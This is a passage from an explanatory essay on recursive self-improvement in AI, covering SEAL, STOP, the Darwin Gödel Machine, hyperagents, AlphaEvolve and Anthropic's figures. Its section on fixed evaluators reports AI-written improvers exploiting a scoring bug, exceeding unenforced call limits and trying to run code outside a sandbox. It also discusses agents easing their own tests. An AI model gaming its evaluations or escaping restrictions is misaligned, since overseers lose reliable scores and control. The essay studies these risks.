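| SEAL's trained exploration | The vision model's own predictions | 35.35 |
| Random movement | The 3D map | 35.43 |
| An earlier method that covers as much area as possible | The 3D map | 38.90 |
| SEAL's trained exploration | The 3D map | 40.02 |

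Trained exploration without the map added about 0.5 points, and the map with random movement added about 0.6, but trained exploration and the map together added 5.2. An agent that tested the two changes separately might have rejected both. The earlier exploration method did nearly as well with the map, though, so most of the gain required only reasonably thorough exploration of the home.

Chaplot and colleagues then put the retrained vision model into a separate navigation program that searches homes for a named type of object. The program's success rate rose from 54.4% to 62.7%, although they changed nothing else in it. The vision model still produced the same kinds of output, so SEAL avoided the interface problem that often comes with replacing a vision encoder.

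### Whether SEAL's loop was ever closed

Chaplot and colleagues describe SEAL as closing the loop between action and perception. The agent's actions improved its vision, and the better vision improved another program's actions. But they did not put the better vision back into SEAL to train a new exploration policy. For the extra trip through each test home, they repeated the labelling and retraining, but not the training of the exploration policy. The resulting gain of 1.2 points also can't be used to estimate the loop gain, because the agent had explored the same homes in which its vision was then tested.

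A full second round could plausibly have helped. Unlike the robot's vision in case A, SEAL's vision model contributes to its own retraining, because it supplies both the reward for exploring and the scores the agent uses to make its labels. A better model might therefore lead to better exploration and labels, which could improve the model again. This makes the vision model part of the system that does the improving, even though it cannot interpret code or wiring diagrams.

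The same arrangement could also make the vision worse. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of confidently recognising a certain couch from any one position. If the views were independent, it would recognise the couch at least once in 20 views with a probability of

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

The map would then label the couch correctly in most cases. But suppose the model also has a 1% chance per view of confidently mistaking a coffee table for a chair. By the same calculation, it would have an 18% chance of making this mistake at least once in 20 views, and the map could then apply the wrong label to all 20 images. Neighbouring views are not really independent, so the true figures would differ, but keeping the highest score would still preserve confident mistakes along with correct labels.

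Chaplot and colleagues acknowledge that SEAL amplifies such errors. They add that the agent can't learn about an object it never recognises from any angle. A second round might overcome part of this limit, because a model that had learned to recognise more couches from the side could find some it had previously missed. However, the first round might also have made the model more confident when it mistakes coffee tables for chairs.

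The depth and position sensors give the agent some evidence that doesn't depend on the vision model. The agent can use them to tell that two images show the same object, but not whether that object is a chair. People can supply that information with little effort. When Chaplot and colleagues added human labels for ten images, SEAL's score rose from 41.23 to 42.63. Training the original vision model directly on ten labelled images raised its score only from 34.82 to 35.14. The 3D map made each human label more useful by applying it to other views of the same object.

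Researchers could test whether better vision helps with the next improvement by running a second round of training in two ways. In one, the retrained vision model would guide exploration of new homes and label the images. In the other, the original model would do both jobs. Researchers would then train a copy of the retrained model on each set of labelled images and test both copies on human-labelled images from other homes. If the copy trained on the retrained model's data improved more, the earlier gain in vision would have contributed to the later one.

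The computing time required would be modest. Training the exploration policy took about two days on eight graphics processors, collecting the images from each home took minutes, and retraining the vision model took less than three hours. Researchers could also try a faster loop that keeps the old exploration policy and repeats only the labelling and retraining. With the same hardware and a few dozen homes like those in the original experiment, each round would probably take less than a day.

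## Experiments with coding agents that rewrite their own tools

SEAL stopped after one full round, but coding agents have gone through dozens. They can do this because changing one of their tools only requires editing a text file, and an automatic test can score the result. In the experiments below, the agent edits its scaffolding while the base model stays fixed. Most are real examples of case B, and one comes close to case C.

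### An improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program they called an improver. It takes another program and a function that scores such programs, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since an improver is also a program, it can work on itself if it has a way of scoring improvers. STOP scores an improver by the average quality of the solutions it produces:

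û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over a set of tasks

Here I is the improver, L is the language model, s is a first attempt at a task, and u scores solutions to that task. In each round, the current improver searches for a version of itself with a higher û, and that version carries out the next round:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The main test was a puzzle about ten-bit strings. Each string's label depends on whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even, and some labels are wrong. A program has to work out the rule well enough to label new strings. With GPT-4, the average score rose over the first few rounds. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use well-known search methods, such as keeping several promising solutions at once or improving a program one function at a time.

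With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average score fell. Only three of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more. One of its strategies was to replace pieces of text at random, which did little harm to a short solution but damaged the longer code of the improver. When most of GPT-3.5's changes were harmful, STOP sometimes selected an improver that returned its input unchanged. This did no damage, but the improver could no longer improve anything, including itself, so progress ended. Mixtral's scores fell more slowly because most of its edits were harmless, such as better documentation.

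Zelikman and colleagues also tested an improver that had gone through four rounds on the bit puzzle with GPT-4 on five new tasks. It beat the original improver on all of them. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a task about satisfying a list of logical conditions, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on one about assigning facilities to locations. So the improver had become better at improving programs it had never seen, at least for small puzzles with quick tests. It may not have become better at improving itself, which the researchers acknowledge is a separate skill.

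### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP's improver was a single short program, whereas *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) let a complete coding agent rewrite its own code. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but this system relies on test results instead of proofs. The first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could display and edit only whole files.

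The machine keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to become parents, and agents that already have many working children are less likely, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent's test results go into a fixed procedure that produces a proposal for a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
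4. The child attempts ten coding tasks, and then more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Several of the resulting edits closely resemble case B. After these edits, the file tool could display chosen lines and replace one piece of text without overwriting the whole file. Other edits made the agent try each task several times and use another model call to choose the best attempt.

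On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of shorter tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The machine used SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench from which people had tried to remove unsolvable tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. These flaws make the absolute scores hard to interpret, but they matter less for the rise from 20% to 50%, because the first and last agents used the same model on the same benchmark. The machine's best agent on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, where the original agent scored 14.2%, so its edits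 were useful beyond the flawed benchmark.

### How much the recursion added

A higher score does not show that the agents became better at improving themselves, because the first agent might have found the same edits on its own. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the machine with the first agent making every change. They also tried removing the archive or always choosing the top scorer as the parent.

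| Version of the machine | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The score on SWE-bench rose by 19 points when the original agent made every change, and by 30 points in the full machine, where the improver could change too. Letting the improver change added 11 points, a bit more than a third of the total gain. On Polyglot, it added 10 of 24 points. This is some of the most direct evidence that editing scaffolding can be recursive in the sense that matters here, although most of the gain didn't depend on the improver changing.

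In the full version of the machine, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every change. But the figure was also 32.5% without the archive, even though those agents modified themselves. An agent that always builds on its latest version keeps its bad edits, which may cancel the benefit of its good ones.

A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the full machine's result there seems fairly stable. The reduced versions would also need repeated runs to show how much of the gap is due to chance.

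In the Polyglot experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the self-modifications, but the test scores came from a different model, o3-mini. When Claude was tested with the final scaffolding, it scored 33.3%, only slightly above its 32.0% with the original. By this measure, the combination of model and scaffolding that wrote the modifications had barely improved at programming. It may have improved in ways that Polyglot doesn't measure, since most Polyglot tasks involve writing a new solution in one file, whereas self-modification involves editing a large existing program.

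None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the new viewer. That would require the experiment proposed earlier for case B, which compares two copies of an agent that differ only in their viewers.

### Good scores and poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), Wang and colleagues at the Saudi university KAUST report that this assumption is often wrong. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* explains that an agent with a high score may have weak descendants, while a less capable one may start a line that keeps getting better. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents.

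An edit can raise an agent's benchmark score without making the agent better at improving itself. For example, an edit might make it attempt each benchmark task five times and submit the best answer. If it still makes only one attempt when it edits itself, the change won't help it produce better children. Another edit might lead to better children by giving the agent a clearer view of its own code, yet lower its score by slowing it down so that it runs out of time on a few tasks.

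Wang and colleagues therefore judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. In an invented example, agent X scores 50% and its three children score 30%, 35% and 40%. Agent Y scores 40%, and its children score 45%, 50% and 55%. X ranks higher on its own score, but Y's clade averages 47.5% and X's averages 38.75%.

A clade with few members provides little evidence. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine therefore keeps a range of plausible success rates for each clade, which starts wide and narrows as more test results come in. It draws a random value from each range and expands the clade with the highest draw, so a clade whose success rate is uncertain can still be chosen. The method beat earlier self-improving agents on both benchmarks while using less processor time.

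A clade's score is closer to a measure of loop gain than an agent's own score is, but it is still imperfect because children inherit nearly all of their parent's code. If an agent has an excellent file viewer and its children change nothing important, they will all score well without any of them having become better at making improvements. Distinguishing inherited performance from a greater ability to improve would require measuring how much each generation gains over the last.

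*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a later system that changes the information available to the improver. Earlier agents usually decided what to edit by looking at one of their own failed attempts. This one compares its attempt with that of an agent from another lineage on the same task. That makes it easier to see which difference in code mattered, though people designed the comparison.

### Editing the part that makes the edits

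People wrote the procedure that proposes features for the Darwin Gödel Machine. They designed it for coding agents, and no agent can change it. The machine also depends on the fact that getting better at coding tasks can make an agent better at editing its own code. Getting better at writing poetry would not have this effect.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the proposing step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent and a meta agent. The task agent does the job, and the meta agent edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. This makes it the closest existing system to case C, although the base model again stays fixed.

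The agent's jobs included predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 rounds, the median accuracy on papers had risen from 0% to 71%, and the robot score from 0.060 to 0.372. The original agent scored zero on papers because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of that gain came from fixing the format. When the original meta agent made every change, the accuracy on papers stayed at 0% and the robot score reached 0.213.

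The hyperagents' results were closer to those of a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customised for these jobs. That version reached 59% and 0.348, and the difference was not statistically significant. The hyperagents had apparently adapted themselves to the jobs roughly as well as engineers had adapted the older machine.

Zhang and colleagues then moved hyperagents to a third job, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They froze the meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to improve the task agent. They transferred each part separately, which let them find out which one was responsible for the benefit.

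| Part transferred from the earlier jobs | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 points |
| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Meta agents had added tools for tracking scores across generations and a memory for notes about earlier changes. In one run, the notes recorded that generation 55 judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, while generation 64 was more balanced. They included a proposal to combine the strengths of both. A later note recorded that a change had made the reviewing agent too lenient, so that it accepted 94% of papers. The meta agent then wrote stricter criteria for rejection.

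This is good evidence that redesigning a design subsystem can help with many later redesigns, as Sotala expected. But the meta agent was frozen during the test, so the result doesn't show that it had also become better at improving meta agents.

In a longer experiment, the meta agents could keep changing themselves. After 200 rounds of olympiad grading, hyperagents that had started with the transferred code reached 64% and those that had started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred code gave an early lead but no clear advantage at the end. Strong compounding should have widened that lead, unless both groups were approaching a limit on how well this base model could grade. A human-designed grader scored 67% on the same test, so there was at least some room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish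 self-accelerating improvement.

### Whether fixed weights set a limit

Each of these agents kept the same base model throughout, and many researchers think the model's fixed weights cap what the agent can achieve. Zelikman and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of STOP and, for the same reason, don't regard STOP as full RSI. Zhang and colleagues likewise say the Darwin Gödel Machine is inherently limited by its model. STOP's failure with GPT-3.5 supports this view.

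But the scaffolding can matter as much as the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench experiments with other models show this well:

| Base model | Original scaffolding | Best scaffolding found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The newer Claude model did no better than the older one with the original scaffolding, but almost ten points better with the new scaffolding. The same edits raised the score by 40 points with one model and 10 with another, so the model and its tools are also entangled, and it makes little sense to ask how much a tool improves "the agent" without saying which model will use it.

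Later systems are hard to compare. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a score of 56.7% for Wang and colleagues on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and 78.3% for Liu and colleagues on a set with the same name. Liu and colleagues used a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their higher score could reflect a better method of self-improvement, a better model, or both.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, take a position between the two views. They start from simple arithmetic. If quality can't exceed 1 and an agent starts at V₀, its gains η₁, η₂ and so on must satisfy

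η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + ... ≤ 1 − V₀

An agent that starts with a score of 20% can gain at most 80 points, so its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. If the agent can only reach a fixed set of changes, it will level off at the best of them. A new tool may enlarge that set without any change to the weights. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation and keep it for later rounds, which would let it check changes it couldn't check before.

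Fixed weights therefore don't prove that the reachable set is fixed, and progress could speed up before levelling off. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues nevertheless assume that every model has a ceiling that no scaffolding can raise. On that assumption, unbounded RSI would require changing the weights or architecture. They recommend that safety audits track changes to scaffolding, since companies mostly schedule new assessments around training.

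Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their final ceiling is an assumption, and its importance depends on what counts as scaffolding. An agent that can write any program could in principle write one that trains a new neural network, then use that network as a tool. The original weights would stay the same but would no longer limit the agent in the usual way. If the new network counts as scaffolding, the ceiling may be so high that it hardly matters. If it counts as a change of weights, the claim is safer but less informative about what an agent can do while its original model stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues left this kind of self-training for future work because of its cost and complexity.

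Faster progress also doesn't show that an agent can solve new problems. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes proving that a change is an improvement from proving that an agent can now solve something its old resources didn't allow. In the earlier example, the new viewer in case B raised the share of edits that pass from one in twenty to one in ten. If attempts are independent, an agent with the old viewer still has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The new viewer would help the agent succeed sooner without making anything newly possible.

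Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate the two, though they have not run it. It would hold the model fixed and compare four kinds of scaffolding:

- no tools;
- the ability to run tests;
- the ability to run tests and search code;
- the ability to write new tools during the run and keep them.

Researchers would count how many tasks each version of the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If the agent solves tasks with better scaffolding that it never solves without it, the scaffolding has probably expanded the range of tasks the agent can solve. If the count stays the same, the tools only save time.

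The reported data can't settle the question. Agents had four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems, and the average gain per round shrank for both models tested. But these agents were revising their answers, not their own tools, and the problems left unsolved after each round were the harder ones. In a separate set of real development sessions, the amount of code changed also fell from one edit to the next. It fell in a similar way for human programmers before AI tools existed, so levelling off doesn't necessarily mean a fixed model has reached its limit.

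### The fixed evaluator

An agent that could rewrite its own weights would still have to decide which versions to keep. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and in the main hyperagent experiments, people choose the tasks, the scoring rule and the method for picking parents, and the agents can't change them. Zhang and colleagues kept this method fixed in the main experiments to isolate the effect of self-modification, but they report early results in which hyperagents improve it too.

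A fixed test rewards only the abilities it measures, and it measures them imperfectly. Suppose 40 agents each have a true success rate of 30%. On a test with 50 tasks, the highest score would be about 44% by chance alone. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark.

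Agents can also raise their scores through mistakes in the test. In an early version of STOP, a rewritten improver returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1,000%. The code had probably compared each prediction with every label instead of only with its own. With 30 strings, that makes 900 comparisons, and if half of them agree, the code divides 450 by 30 and reports 1,500%. The loop had no check for impossible scores, so it would have ranked a useless improver above every improver whose predictions were scored correctly.

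Limits on an agent's resources can disappear in a similar way. When Zelikman and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the limits on model calls, most early programs stayed within them, but those that exceeded them scored higher and so were kept. In a separate test, GPT-4 wrote 10,000 new versions of the improver, and 0.42% of them tried to run code outside the restricted environment. Comments in the code cited efficiency or a similar reason. Adding a warning did not reduce the rate.

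Some newer systems make the evaluator harder to exploit or let part of it change. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, AIDE² keeps a change it makes to itself only after a hidden evaluation. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the agent that writes solutions and the agent that reviews them evolve together. The reviewer gives an early opinion on each task, but evaluation on the fixed Polyglot benchmark still follows.

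Letting an agent change the whole evaluator would remove the limit but also let the agent make its own test easier. If the agent in case C could replace its recordings of noisy rooms, it might choose harder ones that exposed new weaknesses, or quiet ones that made every design look good, and people couldn't tell which it had done from its score alone. One safeguard would be to let the agent add recordings but never delete any, and have people check a sample of the new ones.

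## Records from AI developers of parts improved by AI

The agents in the coding experiments kept the same base model throughout, but companies that train base models also use AI to improve the training process. Such an improvement can't help the model that proposed it, because that model's training is already over, but it may help the next one. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published figures, nearly all self-reported, on these improvements.

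### A faster kernel for training Gemini

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent of the same name that Google DeepMind built around its Gemini language models. A user gives it a working program, marks the sections it may change, and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve shows Gemini some earlier versions with their scores and asks for an edit. It scores the edited program, adds it to a database and repeats. AlphaEvolve resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine but mostly edits other people's programs. The only part of itself that it evolves is some of its prompt wording.

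One program it improved helps to train Gemini. Training involves multiplying very large grids of numbers, and a small, specialised program called a kernel does this on Google's AI chips. The kernel cuts each grid into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the grid, the chip's memory and what else needs that memory, so engineers had either written rules for choosing it or run a new search for each shape. The loop from Gemini back to Gemini goes as follows:

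1. Researchers chose the kernel. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, Novikov explains that the team looks for critical pieces where a speedup would have the most impact.
2. They collected grid shapes from real use and set half of them aside to test the final rule.
3. Gemini 2.0 models wrote new rules for choosing tile sizes, and AlphaEvolve timed them on real chips. The rules affect only how the kernel divides up the work, so they can't make its answers wrong.
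4. The best rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had designed.
5. Google put the new rule into production, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
6. Google can spend the saved computing time on a larger model, on more experiments or on something unrelated.
7. Staff train a later Gemini model and install it in AlphaEvolve.

AlphaEvolve ran the search in step 3 by itself, but people set it up, put the result into production, and have to complete the last two steps. Novikov and colleagues don't report that the saving led to a better AlphaEvolve. They call the gains "moderate" and say the feedback takes months.

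The two percentages also show roughly how much training time could ever be saved by speeding up this kernel. A program that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that saved 1% of total training time, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the total, so even a kernel that took no time at all would save only about 5%.

A saving of 1% probably does little for the next model. By the conversion Cunningham and colleagues use, it is worth less than a tenth of a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differ by one point. There is more evidence that a better model makes AlphaEvolve better. When Novikov and colleagues restricted AlphaEvolve to a single small model, it did worse at finding new methods of matrix multiplication. So the loop exists, but the step from a faster kernel to a more capable model seems to be its weakest part.

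The saving in engineers' time may matter more than the 1%, because it recurs whenever engineers need a kernel for a new chip, whereas the new rule speeds up only the kernel it was written for. The size of this saving is uncertain. According to the white paper, AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimising a kernel from several months to days, but Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the original time as weeks.

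AlphaEvolve has improved other parts of Google's systems. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, and it made another kernel, used to run a model rather than train it, 32% faster. AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future AI chip. The software that turns such designs into hardware had independently found the same simplification, so AlphaEvolve's edit brought the improvement earlier in the design process but did not make the final chip better.

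Novikov and colleagues suggest a more direct loop, in which Google would train the next base model to reproduce what the current one achieves with AlphaEvolve's help. That could make the model better at finding improvements, not just cheaper to train.

### Anthropic's local and overall figures

Anthropic reports much larger gains on individual tasks. It tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model, while passing every correctness check. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

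Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a real-world training speedup, because it depends on how much the starting code could be improved. Experts had already tuned Google's kernel, so a 23% gain was a good result. The comparison between the two Claude models is more informative, since both started from the same code.

Claude also wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one type of error. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. If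 nobody would have spent those four years, the fixes were useful but did not save Anthropic four years of research.

Anthropic's assessment of AI's overall effect on its research is much more modest. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says the model does not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and is not close to substituting for its research staff. This is consistent with the larger figures for individual tasks. If writing code had taken half of everyone's time, making it eight times as fast would make the whole job only 1.8 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. AI could also be speeding up Anthropic's research considerably without crossing the threshold, which is only for dramatic acceleration.

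Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and that Claude now also checks every proposed change. When Anthropic ran this automatic review on past changes, it found that the review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. This is a useful improvement to an evaluator, but people or other tests would still have to catch the remaining bugs.

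An agent that is better at running experiments doesn't necessarily produce better large models. In one project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. The measure of success was how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of roughly $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". Most of the gain may therefore not have carried over to the models that Anthropic sells.

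Choosing what to do next also remains difficult for Claude models. Anthropic took 129 research sessions in which a person had gone off course and asked Claude models to suggest a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the person's choice 64% of the time. On 127 occasions when the person had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be more useful for correcting a poor line of research than for replacing a good researcher's judgement.

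Outsiders have seen only part of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined claims from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had its own tests of several Claude models and also saw some unpublished results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. The review concerned an earlier report, so it can't confirm the figures from June and July.

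### From writing code to releasing it

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same contrast between local and overall gains among ordinary software developers, outside the AI companies' research teams. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools to estimate how much each developer's activity changed after they adopted the tools. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

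| Output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. The report also included an economist's remark that developers say they can now do a day's work in minutes. Releases can rise more slowly than coding speed because people still have to review the code, combine it with other changes and decide when to publish it. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work that follows.

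A study of four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, found that the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software. Similarly, an AI company that runs more experiments won't necessarily produce a better next model.

To estimate the effect of AI, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who was similarly active in the same week one year earlier. This avoids comparing adopters with people who may be using AI privately. They also ran the analysis on coding tools without AI, to see whether adopting any new tool coincided with a burst of work. These checks make the results more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison, but developers still chose when to adopt. A count of releases may also miss some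 of the benefit if each release now contains more.

The 30% doesn't directly apply to AI companies, because the study doesn't cover software that companies use only internally, which includes most of the code involved in training a model. An AI company might have fewer steps between writing code and benefiting from it, but it might also have a worse bottleneck, since someone has to pay for the computing power to test each idea. Even so, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code is compatible with a much smaller increase in research progress.

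### Whether the system has a "self"

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that AI is already improving recursively through a whole research system, rather than through the single self-modifying machine most people imagined. He describes many specialised tools that each make some part of the research easier. People combine these tools, and the resulting research produces better ones.

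One of Drexler's examples is automatic differentiation, software that calculates how a change in each of a network's weights would affect its error. Researchers used to derive and program these calculations by hand for each family of models. Theano and later libraries automated the work, which made it practical for many more people to build neural networks. He says removing one bottleneck brings only incremental change, while removing all of them would be a revolution. The earlier illustration of loop gain gave a similar result.

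On this account, the improvement is recursive but mostly isn't self-improvement. Theano belonged to no agent, and people at many organisations used it. Even in the Gemini loop, one model proposed the rule, engineers installed it, and a later model benefited. Drexler therefore calls the process "systemic" recursive improvement. This describes current AI research well but, like the loose definitions of RSI, it also covers a lot of earlier technology. AI might change how much of the work the tools do and how quickly the gains feed back into further improvement, but Drexler's account doesn't measure either of these.

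On the opposing view, a laboratory and its models form one improving system. Novikov and colleagues come close to this view when they write that Gemini, through AlphaEvolve, "optimizes its own training process". Google DeepMind keeps the changes it makes, tests them and uses the improved system in the next round. By Clark and Chalmers's test of reliable coupling, the kernel could be part of this larger system, just as the viewer in case B is part of the coding agent. The 23% speedup would then come from an agent changing one of its own specialised subsystems.

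This way of drawing the boundary is hard to refute, but it has some awkward consequences. Any company that improved its own tools would be improving itself, with or without AI. One tool could also serve two "selves" at once, if a rival of Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of its own models. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced that Google would offer AlphaEvolve to cloud customers, and it became generally available in July 2026.

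A more serious problem is that the view doesn't account for how much people contribute. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers and one with ten researchers and a great many agents would both count as self-improving systems. Even if they made equal progress, people's ability to check the work and stop it would probably differ a great deal. Anthropic's definition of RSI reflects this difference by requiring a model to build its successor autonomously.

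### What caused the progress

A record of AI's contributions doesn't measure how much progress they caused. Engineers might eventually have found the new tiling rule themselves. If that would have taken another six months, AlphaEvolve contributed six months of 1% savings and saved some engineering time, rather than providing a permanent 1% saving. Companies also choose which results to publish, so we can't infer from a handful of successes how often AlphaEvolve fails to improve a system.

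Staff estimates aren't a reliable substitute for direct comparisons of work done with and without AI. The fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's researchers was the median answer in a poll of 130 employees, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. The company cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Demirer and colleagues mention one direct comparison, a randomised trial from 2025 in which coding agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, though those agents were much weaker than current ones.

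Faster progress doesn't prove that AI is helping to improve AI. The Hacker News user andsoitis quoted a passage from an Anthropic system card, apparently the one for Mythos Preview, which described an upward bend in the trend of model capabilities. The size of the bend varied considerably with the data and method. Anthropic attributed it to specific advances that human researchers made without meaningful help from the models of the time. An outsider who saw only the trend could easily have credited Claude with the speedup.

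Steady progress could lead readers to underestimate AI's contribution. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI might be doing a lot to keep progress from slowing.

An AI company could learn more by randomly giving some research teams its latest model and others an older one. It could then measure how much the latest model speeds up the teams' work, but not how much it improves the next base model, because discoveries from all the teams go into that same model. To measure that improvement, the company would have to train a second model without AI's contributions, which it is unlikely to do just for a comparison because leading models are so expensive to train.
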